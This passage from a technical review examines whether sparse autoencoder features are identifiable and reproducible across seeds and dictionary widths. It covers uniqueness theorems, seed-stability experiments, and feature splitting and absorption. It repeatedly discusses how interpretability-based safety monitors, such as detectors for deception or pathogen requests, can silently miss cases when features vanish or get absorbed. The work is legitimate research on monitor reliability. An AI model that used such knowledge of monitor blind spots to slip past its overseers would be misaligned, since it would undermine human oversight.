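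*Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2018) shows that the cautious version can be much stricter than necessary. For square dictionaries, which have as many features as dimensions, it gives a sufficient and almost necessary condition for local identifiability. This condition allows the number of active features to grow in proportion to $1/\mu^2$ instead of $1/\mu$. Ignoring constants, at $\mu = 0.035$ that means about 800 active features instead of about 28. The number of data points needed grows only like $M \log M$. In one example, two directions with a cosine of 0.7 remain identifiable.

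However, their result shows only that the true dictionary is a local optimum, meaning that small changes to it increase the L1 objective. Training with another seed could still reach a different optimum. The result also doesn't cover dictionaries with more features than dimensions, which nearly all SAEs use.

### Three features in one plane

Uniqueness can fail when three of a dictionary's features lie in the same plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionary has a spark of at most 3, and the condition fails for every $k$ of 2 or more.

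Suppose a dictionary has the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation $(2, 1)$ equals both $2d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + \sqrt{2}\,d_3$. Both codes have two active features, no negative values and no error. A monitor that watches feature 2 would raise an alarm under the first code but not the second. An L1 penalty would favour the second code, whose values add up to 2.41 instead of 3, but the TopK rule does not favour either.

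The directions may be uncertain too. If every activation mixes at least two features from the plane, the data points spread over the plane without lining up along any of the true directions, and several sets of directions can reconstruct them.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They built a dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in general directions and 20 in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. They trained TopK SAEs with several seeds and measured how often each feature reappeared in another run. The 80 general features reappeared almost every time, and the learned versions closely matched the true ones. Those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. If a match requires a cosine of 0.7, as in their main experiments, one random direction in the plane would match a given feature about as often.

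Only the features in the plane were affected, and the runs still partly agreed on the plane itself. Gerasimov and colleagues also partly recovered the true directions in the plane by grouping data points on which one unstable feature was active. They caution that this shows one way instability can arise, and that real unstable features may have other causes.

Nelson and colleagues use the same geometry to prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable feature activations. They construct a dictionary with two extra directions in the plane of two existing features. For any encoder that reconstructs the data from this dictionary within some error, another encoder gives exactly the same reconstruction using different active features. Two training runs could therefore learn identical directions but activate different features on the same data.

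The theorem establishes that such dictionaries exist, but not how often training produces them. In the proof, all the directions lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, whereas real activations spread over many more dimensions. The second encoder may also need negative feature values, which most SAEs don't allow.

### Can a TopK SAE meet the conditions?

Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs can satisfy the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem, and that this explains why these SAEs are more consistent than other designs. A TopK SAE produces $k$-sparse codes by construction, and training pushes its reconstruction error towards zero. For the remaining condition, on the spark, they use what they call the round-trip property, which says that decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result should return the same code.

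The property implies a spark above $2k$. If the spark were $2k$ or lower, two different $k$-sparse codes would decode to the same activation. The encoder returns only one code per activation, so at least one of the two would fail the round trip. Song and colleagues show that the property follows from two assumptions about training. The SAE must reconstruct every training activation with zero error, and every possible $k$-sparse code must be the code of some training activation.

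No real SAE has zero error. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the TopK dictionary left about 11% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Finite data also can't cover every code, because there are infinitely many. Song and colleagues acknowledge that diverse text can only approximate complete coverage.

The two assumptions also conflict. For a standard TopK encoder to return every code exactly when $k$ is 2 or more, row $j$ of $W_{enc}$ must give 1 for feature $j$'s direction and 0 for every other feature's direction, so $W_{enc}D$ must be the $M \times M$ identity matrix. This product has rank at most $n$, so it cannot be the identity when there are more features than dimensions. The proof is correct, but no SAE with this kind of encoder and more features than dimensions can satisfy its premises. At best, the encoder can do well on the codes that actually occur.

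Even if an SAE could satisfy every condition, gradient-based training might not find the solution. The theorem compares dictionaries that already fit the data perfectly, and training may stop at one that doesn't.

Wang, Quach and colleagues generated 100,000 data points from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active features per point and some features much more common than others. The spark condition holds with high probability in this setting. Over ten seeds, an ordinary SAE that kept the five largest values matched the true directions with an average cosine of only 0.479. A version that trained its features in a fixed order, freezing them one after another, reached 0.814 and cut the reconstruction error by more than two-thirds. Better solutions therefore existed than those the ordinary SAE found.

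The ordinary runs also agreed with one another (0.572) more than with the true features. Agreement between runs was therefore not a lower bound on recovery of the true features here, although Song and colleagues had treated it as a practical one.

### Matched, excess and insufficient width

Song and colleagues ran their own artificial tests of dictionaries that are the wrong size. They paired the directions of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average absolute cosine, and reported that average. It measures recovery when a learned dictionary is compared with the true one, and agreement when dictionaries from two runs are compared.

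| True features | Width | $k$ | Recovery of true dictionary | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | about the same |
| 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The first row is the earlier example with 16 features and $k = 3$. The team used 50,000 random data points, slightly more than the 44,800 that Hillar and Sommer require for 95% confidence, so the theory predicts the good result. An L1 SAE reached only 0.63 on the same data, even though the data determined the dictionary.

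With twice as many features as necessary, the SAE still found the true directions, but two runs agreed less. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, meaning that several learned features resemble the same true one and different runs learn different versions. Part of the gap between recovery and agreement comes from how they calculate the scores. Recovery averages over the 80 best matches, while agreement averages over all 160 features, including the surplus. If 80 pairs agreed at 0.95 and the other 80 at 0.59, the average would be 0.77, so the lower agreement score is compatible with the useful features returning quite reliably. The SAE also recovered the true directions even though Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee no longer applies at twice the true width.

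When the dictionary's width is insufficient, a score of about 0.75 is only modestly better than chance. In a nearly identical test, where Song and colleagues report 20-dimensional activations, recovery was 0.742 and agreement 0.621. In 20 dimensions, a random direction already has a cosine of roughly 0.65 with the nearest of 800 random directions. Language models probably have more concepts than any dictionary has features, so the insufficient-width row may be the closest to practice.

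Rare features fared worst. Song and colleagues divided the 800 true features into ten equal groups and made some groups much more common than others, in roughly the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The SAE had only 80 features to distribute, and it gave the common groups more than their share. In one run, the number of features $D_i$ that went to group $i$ followed

$$D_i \propto p_i^{1.34},$$

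where $p_i$ is the group's frequency. By this formula the most common group, with 34% of the data, gets about 36 of the 80 features. The rarest group, with 3.4% of the data, gets fewer than two to represent 80 concepts.

In a larger simulation with 400,000 true features, common features also reappeared more reliably than rare ones, and the pattern strengthened as the dictionary grew from 80 to 10,000 features. This is a problem for safety monitors, which are often meant to detect things that are rare in ordinary text.

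Song and colleagues also varied $k$, using data with eight active features per point. Recovery was best at $k = 8$. It fell steeply when $k$ was too small, because the SAE had to merge or ignore features, and more gently when $k$ was too large. They suggest choosing a value slightly too high when the true number is unknown. The theorem cannot explain this result, because the data had only eight dimensions and almost any eight directions in that space can rebuild every point exactly. The dictionary's spark is at most 9, while uniqueness would require more than 16.

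### Three obstacles in ordinary SAEs

Nelson and colleagues name three properties of ordinary SAEs that stand in the way of a guarantee.

The first obstacle is that most SAEs allow only positive feature values. If a concept can vary in both directions, the dictionary needs one feature for $d$ and another for $-d$, which uses up width and makes the coherence close to 1. The second obstacle is dictionary conditioning, which depends on how close to perpendicular the features that fire together are. Researchers don't know whether trained dictionaries are conditioned well enough. The third obstacle is the encoder. Finding the best sparse code is hard even with a known dictionary, and a single matrix multiplication may not be able to do it.

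To separate these effects, they generated noise-free data from 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active features per point and both positive and negative values. The true directions were random in one version of the data and clustered in the other, as related concepts might be. They trained dictionaries whose width matched the number of true directions and removed the obstacles one at a time. The table shows how well two runs agreed on directions, measured by average cosine, and on firing, measured by the share of features active in either run that were active in both.

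| Design | Directions, random | Firing, random | Directions, clustered | Firing, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.633 | 0.149 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.804 | 0.393 |
| Also a penalty on overlapping features | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.843 | 0.497 |
| Also a five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.932 | 0.873 |

Allowing negative values affected the directions by far the most. The standard SAE would have needed two features for each true direction, so a dictionary that seemed to have the right width was half as wide as it needed to be.

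With random directions and negative values allowed, two runs learned almost the same dictionary but shared only about 26 of the 40 active features on a typical point. Replacing the encoders with a slower algorithm that chooses features one by one raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder. This affects monitors because they use the encoder's output. The five-step encoder fixed the problem on artificial data, but it did not make dictionaries more repeatable on language-model activations.

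Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result that is closer to practice than the older theorems. They require features to be close to perpendicular only in combinations that occur. Take the features active on either of two inputs, and let $z$ be any list of values for them. The dictionary must satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for some $\delta$ below 1. The data must also be varied enough to tell features apart. For each feature there must be two inputs that have only that feature in common, and no two features may always fire together. If two SAEs meet these conditions and their error is small enough on every input, their directions and feature values agree up to order and sign, with a discrepancy that shrinks to zero along with the error.

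After the paper was accepted, the team checked its proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that one assumption about the variety of the data was too weak. It required enough variety among inputs that activate the same features in the first SAE, but the proof needed those inputs to have the same active features as one another in the second SAE too. They strengthened the assumption and repaired the proof. The Lean version covers a non-probabilistic form of the main argument.

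Even in the ideal case of $\delta = 0$, the theorem requires the error to be below $\zeta/(24\sqrt{k})$, where $\zeta$ measures the variety of the codes and cannot be much larger than the length of an activation. For $k = 40$, the error must be less than 0.7% of the activation's length on every input. Nelson and colleagues' standard TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, had a typical error of about 41%, roughly 60 times too large.

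## Do the same features return under a new random seed?

SAEs trained on language models are not guaranteed to learn the same features each time, so researchers have measured how often they do. They train two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed and check what share of the features in one have a counterpart in the other. In the main experiments, this share ranges from 30% to about 75%, depending on the model, the SAE and what counts as a counterpart. These figures are averages over some features that return almost every time and others that almost never do.

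### Pairing the features of two dictionaries

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in dictionary A with the feature in dictionary B that has the highest cosine similarity to it, so two features in A can share a match. One-to-one matching doesn't allow this, and uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. When two features in A are both closest to the same feature in B, at least one of them gets a less similar match.

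In practice, nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm give nearly the same results. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran both on the same dictionaries, the sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%, and Paulo and Belrose also found almost no difference. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less compute, because the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the dictionary width.

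Most studies then call two features the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. Chance would almost never produce such a match. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of only about 0.14 with the nearest of 16,384 other random directions. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart, so the new feature may fire on somewhat different text.

The alternative is to average the cosines without a threshold, as in the tests on artificial data. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of *Position*, define the mean correlation score of two dictionaries of width $M$ as

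$$\frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. A score of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the features returned. If every feature came back slightly rotated, with a cosine of 0.80, the score would be 0.80 and all of them would pass the 0.7 threshold. If half came back exactly and the other half had a cosine of 0.60, the score would again be 0.80, but only half would pass.

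A third choice is whether to compare the decoder's directions or the encoder's detectors. A monitor uses only the detectors. Paulo and Belrose pair features once by decoder and once by encoder, and count a feature as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count alongside two looser scores, the average nearest-neighbour cosine and the share of features whose nearest neighbour exceeds 0.7. The strict count is the most relevant to a monitor, because features in two dictionaries can have nearly the same decoder directions and still fire differently.

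Descriptions of matched features suggest that cosine tracks meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both features in each matched pair, then rate the descriptions' similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, and features with similar descriptions may still fire on different tokens.

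### From reassurance to 42%

Early results looked good. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained L1 SAEs on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and two seeds gave similar features. SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output, not to rebuild the activations, learned quite different features from one seed to the next, which suggests that many different dictionaries can support the same output. When the team also penalised errors in the activations of later layers, the features were again similar across seeds.

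Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with different random seeds on the output of one feedforward block in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the features were shared between two seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

The cosines of the matched pairs formed two groups, one high and one low, with few in between. In one high-cosine pair, both features fired on percent signs. In a pair with a cosine of 0.10, one feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and the other on single characters inside longer words.

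Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries and compared all 36 pairs to find out whether more runs would eventually turn up every feature. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of returning in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Some features must therefore be much more likely to return than others. The share without a counterpart fell slowly with more runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some features might never reappear no matter how many dictionaries one trained.

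A feature with a good explanation may still not return under a new seed. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use it to predict which passages would activate the feature. Features found in more runs had better explanations on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. The feature for country names in court citations, for example, had a prediction accuracy of 0.865. A team could understand the alarms from a monitor built on such a feature and still fail to find the feature again after retraining the dictionary.

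Song and colleagues are more optimistic and describe high consistency as achievable with the right design and training. They trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and measured a mean correlation score of about 0.80. But about 17% of the matched pairs in their TopK comparison had a cosine below 0.58 and would fail the usual threshold.

| Study | Model | Width | Measure | Result |
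|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Detector and direction both match | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Detector and direction both match | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Mean correlation score | 0.80 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | Mean correlation score | 0.79 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Nearest direction matches | 75% |

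The results differ partly because the studies used different measures and different parts of the model, and because smaller dictionaries tend to overlap more. Paulo and Belrose kept the training data in the same order across runs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their figures isolate the effect of the starting weights. In practice, a team that retrains a dictionary will often change the data as well.

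Features can look more universal than they are if an experiment never changes the seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its large public collection. Paulo and Belrose think this probably contributed to the good matches an earlier study found between features of neighbouring layers in that collection.

### Ninety-six dictionaries on GPT-2

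Two or three runs are enough to estimate how many features return, but not which ones return reliably. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, $k = 64$ and 1 billion tokens of web text. They took one dictionary as the reference and defined each of its features' reappearance rate as the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to that feature.

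The average rate was 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable, returning in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and 10% were unstable, returning in at most four. The remaining 38% fell in between. A broader comparison in the same paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer, width and $k$, so these shares are uncertain by several percentage points.

The stable and unstable shares also depend on the model and layer. At the same width, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B to 22% in an early layer of GPT-2. The stable share ranged from 68% in that Gemma layer to 34% in that GPT-2 layer. Instability generally fell with depth in both models, but not always in Pythia-160M.

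Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more training, the unstable share of features fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that features will return under a new seed. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares every stability score with the score that random dictionaries would get. In runs with limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between two seeds' directions was still within 1.5% of that random baseline. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

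Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the stable features were an artefact of the SAE or the text by repeating the SAE training on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable over a wide range of matching thresholds. The stable features therefore reflect something that GPT-2 had learned. Automatically written explanations did not reveal the difference, because those for the random model's features could also score highly.

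### What the unstable features do

The unstable features mostly responded to spelling and punctuation. Typical explanations described words beginning with "Tro" or containing "cran". Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings, such as reflexive pronouns or words expressing uncertainty. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

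GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with 88% accuracy on 100 test cases. But all the test features came from the two extremes, so the model would probably do worse on the 38% in between.

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured how much stable and unstable features contribute to the SAE's reconstructions. They set a random selection of features to zero, rebuilt the activations from the rest and measured how much of the original variation remained. Unstable features fire less often and less strongly, so the team removed four of them for every stable feature to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features still made little difference, while removing the stable ones caused a much larger loss. The results were similar when the team inserted the rebuilt activations into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

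The features that disappear mostly contribute little, which is reassuring for anyone who uses a dictionary to explain a model's typical behaviour. It is less reassuring for monitors, because both tests average over ordinary text. A feature that fires only when someone asks how to spread a pathogen would barely affect either average, even if a monitor depended on it.

### The same region, divided differently

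An unstable feature may disappear from the next dictionary without the information it carried being lost. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the regions of activation space that stable and unstable features occupy, using effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions fills. With equal numbers of features in each set, the unstable features filled about 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and the stable ones about 80%.

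Unstable features from different seeds lay in much the same region. The main dimensions of the unstable set in one dictionary accounted well for the unstable sets in others. The team trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions, and it worked almost as well on a dictionary from another seed as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 of about 0.7. Different runs therefore seem to divide the same region into different features, as they did with the features confined to one plane in the team's artificial data.

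A monitor that combines many features could therefore recover the information after retraining by learning new weights. But even at 59%, the shared region covers about 450 dimensions, far too many to represent a single concept such as deception. Finding the right direction within it would again require labelled examples, which could instead be used to train a plain probe.

### Is TopK more or less repeatable than L1?

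The studies contradict one another on which kind of SAE to choose. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for L1 SAEs than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even with similar numbers of active features. They suggest that TopK may suffer more from local optima because its rule is discontinuous, so a tiny change in an activation can replace one active feature with another.

Song and colleagues found the opposite. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAE scored 0.82 in the preprint's detailed results, compared with 0.49 for JumpReLU and 0.47 for L1. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK scored 0.79, JumpReLU 0.74 and L1 0.57.

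Gerasimov and colleagues agree with Paulo and Belrose. Their results on GPT-2 also include explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE rebuilds:

| SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
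| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Rare and dead features probably explain much of the contradiction. A dead feature never fires, so little in training pushes it towards the same direction in every run. Song and colleagues report that their L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries on Pythia-160M had many rare or dead features, which lowered the average score. If half the features in a dictionary had a cosine of 0.80 and the other half only the 0.14 expected by chance, the mean would be 0.47. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that reactivates dead features, and almost none of their L1 features were unstable. Monitors don't use dead features, so an average that includes them understates how well an L1 dictionary would work for monitoring.

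Tuning also affects consistency. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each design its highest consistency. For TopK on Pythia-160M, that was $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues used 64 in their main experiments. Their table shows that TopK features become more stable as $k$ falls. The best L1 penalty on Pythia-160M was also the strongest Song and colleagues tried, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

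Weaker reconstruction explains only part of the L1 dictionaries' greater stability on GPT-2. L1 dictionaries reconstruct activations less well than TopK dictionaries with similar numbers of active features, which may make their features easier to reproduce under a new seed. But the L1 dictionary with 91 active features and the TopK dictionary with 32 have almost the same explained variance, and the L1 features are still more stable. JumpReLU with 93 active features matches the reconstruction of TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable features.

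All the results in favour of L1 come from GPT-2, and both comparisons by Song and colleagues come from other models. Computing both kinds of score on the same dictionaries, with dead features removed, would show how much of the disagreement is due to the models. Until someone does that, a team choosing a dictionary for a monitor should measure repeatability on its own model instead of inferring it from the type of SAE.

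### Rare features and safety

As in the artificial data, features that fire often are generally more repeatable. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from two TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M by how often they fired:

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
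| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A simple explanation is that the dictionary has fewer examples of rare features to learn from. At these rates, a feature in the rarest group would fire on about 50 to 1,200 of the 500 million training tokens.

Song and colleagues grouped each pair by the lower of its two features' firing rates, which may exaggerate the trend. If a common feature has no real counterpart and the algorithm pairs it with a rare leftover feature, the failed match counts against rare features. Individual results also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28 in the rarest group.

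Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relationship between how often a feature fires and whether it returns. The most frequent features returned in all eight other dictionaries and the least frequent in none, but many features without a counterpart fired more often than features that always returned. In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Frequency helps predict which features will return, but it is not enough to determine whether any single feature will.

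Safety monitors look for some concepts that are common in web text, such as insults, and others that are rare, such as keeping a pathogen viable in an aerosol. The features for the rare concepts are likely to be among the less repeatable ones. Song and colleagues warn that rare but ethically significant features may be less consistent, and that researchers may overlook them as a result. The frequency that matters is the one in the dictionary's training text, so a concept that is common in a service's traffic can still have an unstable feature.

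In GPT-2, however, features tied to meaning were more stable than those tied to spelling, and deception and harassment are matters of meaning. It is therefore hard to predict whether a feature for a rare but meaningful concept will be stable.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether safety features return under a new seed. None of these seed experiments reports how often a feature for deception, refusal or biological weapons returns. Barez and colleagues write in their November 2026 survey that frequent, clear features generally tend to be stable while rare or context-specific ones vary, but they give no figure for safety features either.

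The experiments also used much smaller dictionaries than the best-known safety work. Their largest had about 131,000 features, while the dictionary with the toxic persona feature had 2.1 million and Anthropic's largest had 34 million. A small dictionary may have no feature for a rare danger, so its stability figures are weak evidence about how stable such a feature would be in a large one.

To test directly whether a monitor would still work under a new seed, researchers would need labelled examples of the dangerous behaviour and several dictionaries trained with different seeds. For each safety feature in one dictionary, they could find the closest feature in each of the others and check whether it detects the same examples. This would be better evidence than the cosine similarity between the features.

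### From one feature to a whole monitor

A monitor that needs several specific features is less repeatable than any of them. Suppose it uses ten features, each of which returns with probability 0.75, and suppose that they return independently. The chance that all ten return is

$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.06,$$

or 6%. If each returned with probability 0.95, the chance would be $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, or 60%. For a three-feature decision tree like the one for biological weapons, the corresponding figures are 42% and 86%.

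The independence assumption may well be wrong. Features from the same unstable region probably depend on one another, because a run that divides the region differently changes many of them at once. If ten features, each with a 0.75 probability of returning, always returned or failed together, all ten would return in 75% of runs. If their failures overlapped as little as possible, the ten might never all return in the same run. Gerasimov and colleagues reasonably treat runs as independent when they estimate a single feature's return rate, but features within a run can still depend on one another.

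The average is also misleading when most features are either very stable or very unstable. Imagine a monitor with nine features that return in 99% of runs and one that returns in 2%. If every feature returned at their average rate of about 0.89, all ten would return together 32% of the time. The real chance, still assuming independence, is $0.99^9 \times 0.02$, or less than 2%. Without the unstable feature, the other nine would all return 91% of the time. The monitor's owner would therefore gain far more from finding and replacing that one feature than from improving the whole dictionary's average.

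A classifier that sums 1,000 features can still work if some of them don't return. At an average reappearance rate of 0.75, it would keep about 750. It would still need new weights and a new threshold, because a feature matched at a cosine of 0.7 may fire at a different strength or on different inputs.

Checking individual features takes more runs than scoring a whole dictionary. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a steady estimate of the mean correlation score. But a feature that returns in only 75% of runs has a 42% chance of returning in all of three further runs, so passing that test is weak evidence that a feature is stable. A team would need to see a feature return in 59 further runs without a failure to establish with 95% confidence that it returns at least 95% of the time.

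## What happens to a feature when the dictionary changes size?

Training a wider dictionary to cover more concepts can disturb a monitor's features more than retraining with a new seed does. Some features reappear almost unchanged, while others split into several narrower ones. A feature can also keep its general meaning but stop firing on particular cases, which is especially dangerous for a monitor because the feature still looks like the old one.

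### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow features in a larger one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one firing on letters in base64, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text. If the narrow features together cover everything the broad one did, the dictionary has lost nothing, but a monitor now needs all of them.

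In feature absorption, a broad feature survives but no longer fires where a narrower feature has taken over. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-feature dictionary had a feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". The corresponding feature in a 1,000-feature dictionary did not fire on "Lily", because a separate feature for that name fired instead. Anyone who looked at the broad feature's strongest examples would still label it "female words".

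Absorption occurs because SAE training rewards using fewer features. Suppose that a broad concept has direction $b$ and a specific one has direction $s$, that the two are perpendicular and of length 1, and that the specific concept never appears without the broad one. When both are present, the activation is

$$b + s = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{b+s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The left side uses two features, each with a value of 1. The right side uses a single narrow feature that already contains the broad direction, so the broad feature can stay inactive. Both sides reconstruct the activation exactly, but the right side needs only one active feature, with a value of 1.41 rather than a total of 2. An L1 penalty therefore favours absorption, as does any penalty or limit on the number of active features. Wider dictionaries have room for more narrow features, so broad features can fail to activate on more of the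 inputs where they apply.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) confirmed this with artificial data built from four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature fired only alongside the first, the SAE still learned the first feature's direction perfectly, but its detector for that feature no longer fired when the second was present. The first feature was present in 25% of the data and the second in 5%, so the detector missed a fifth of the cases it should have caught. Matching by decoder direction would have scored this feature as a perfect match.

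### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in a language model using a concept with known correct answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and then found the dictionary feature whose detector was most similar to the probe. The dictionaries came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

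In one of the smaller dictionaries, feature 6510 detected words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of them but not on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Feature 1085's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

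The team tested whether the model used this information by setting feature 1085 to zero, which greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction. The narrow feature had absorbed the spelling information along with the word's meaning.

To count splits, the team added features to a classifier one at a time and treated a rise in F1 of more than 0.03 as evidence of another piece. For example, one dictionary had separate features for words beginning with a capital L and a small l. To count absorption, they looked for words on which the probe identified the letter correctly but all the letter's features were silent. They also required that one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate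 is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words with absorption}}{\text{words the probe identifies correctly}}.$$

This measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses broad features that fire too weakly and broad features absorbed by several narrow ones together. Even so, the team found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. No dictionary's letter features matched the probes' average F1.

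These rates may not carry over to safety features. Spelling is an unusual concept, and on GPT-2 spelling features were the most likely to disappear under a new seed. But absorption arises when one concept implies another, which is common in safety categories. For example, a request for a poison recipe is always a harmful request. A "harmful request" feature could therefore fail to fire on poison recipe requests if the dictionary has a more specific feature for them.

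### Moving features between dictionaries

A wider dictionary could contain new information or merely divide the old information more finely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed two methods to tell these apart. They wanted to know whether SAEs converge on a "canonical" set of features, one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

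Their first method, stitching, works because an SAE's output is a sum of separate contributions. One can add the contribution of a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller dictionary's output and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the feature duplicates something already there, which the sum then counts twice.

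Trying every combination would take too much computation, so the researchers sorted features by their highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller dictionary. On GPT-2, features below 0.7 tended to reduce the error and those above it tended to increase it. On Gemma 2 2B, the dividing line was about 0.4. A team that applied the usual 0.7 threshold to those Gemma dictionaries would therefore count many features as lost even though the other dictionary still held much of their information.

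Of the 1,536 features in the larger GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) counted as new compared with the 768-feature dictionary. Adding them all to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One new feature fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Random variation between training runs explains little of this, because 94% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same width.

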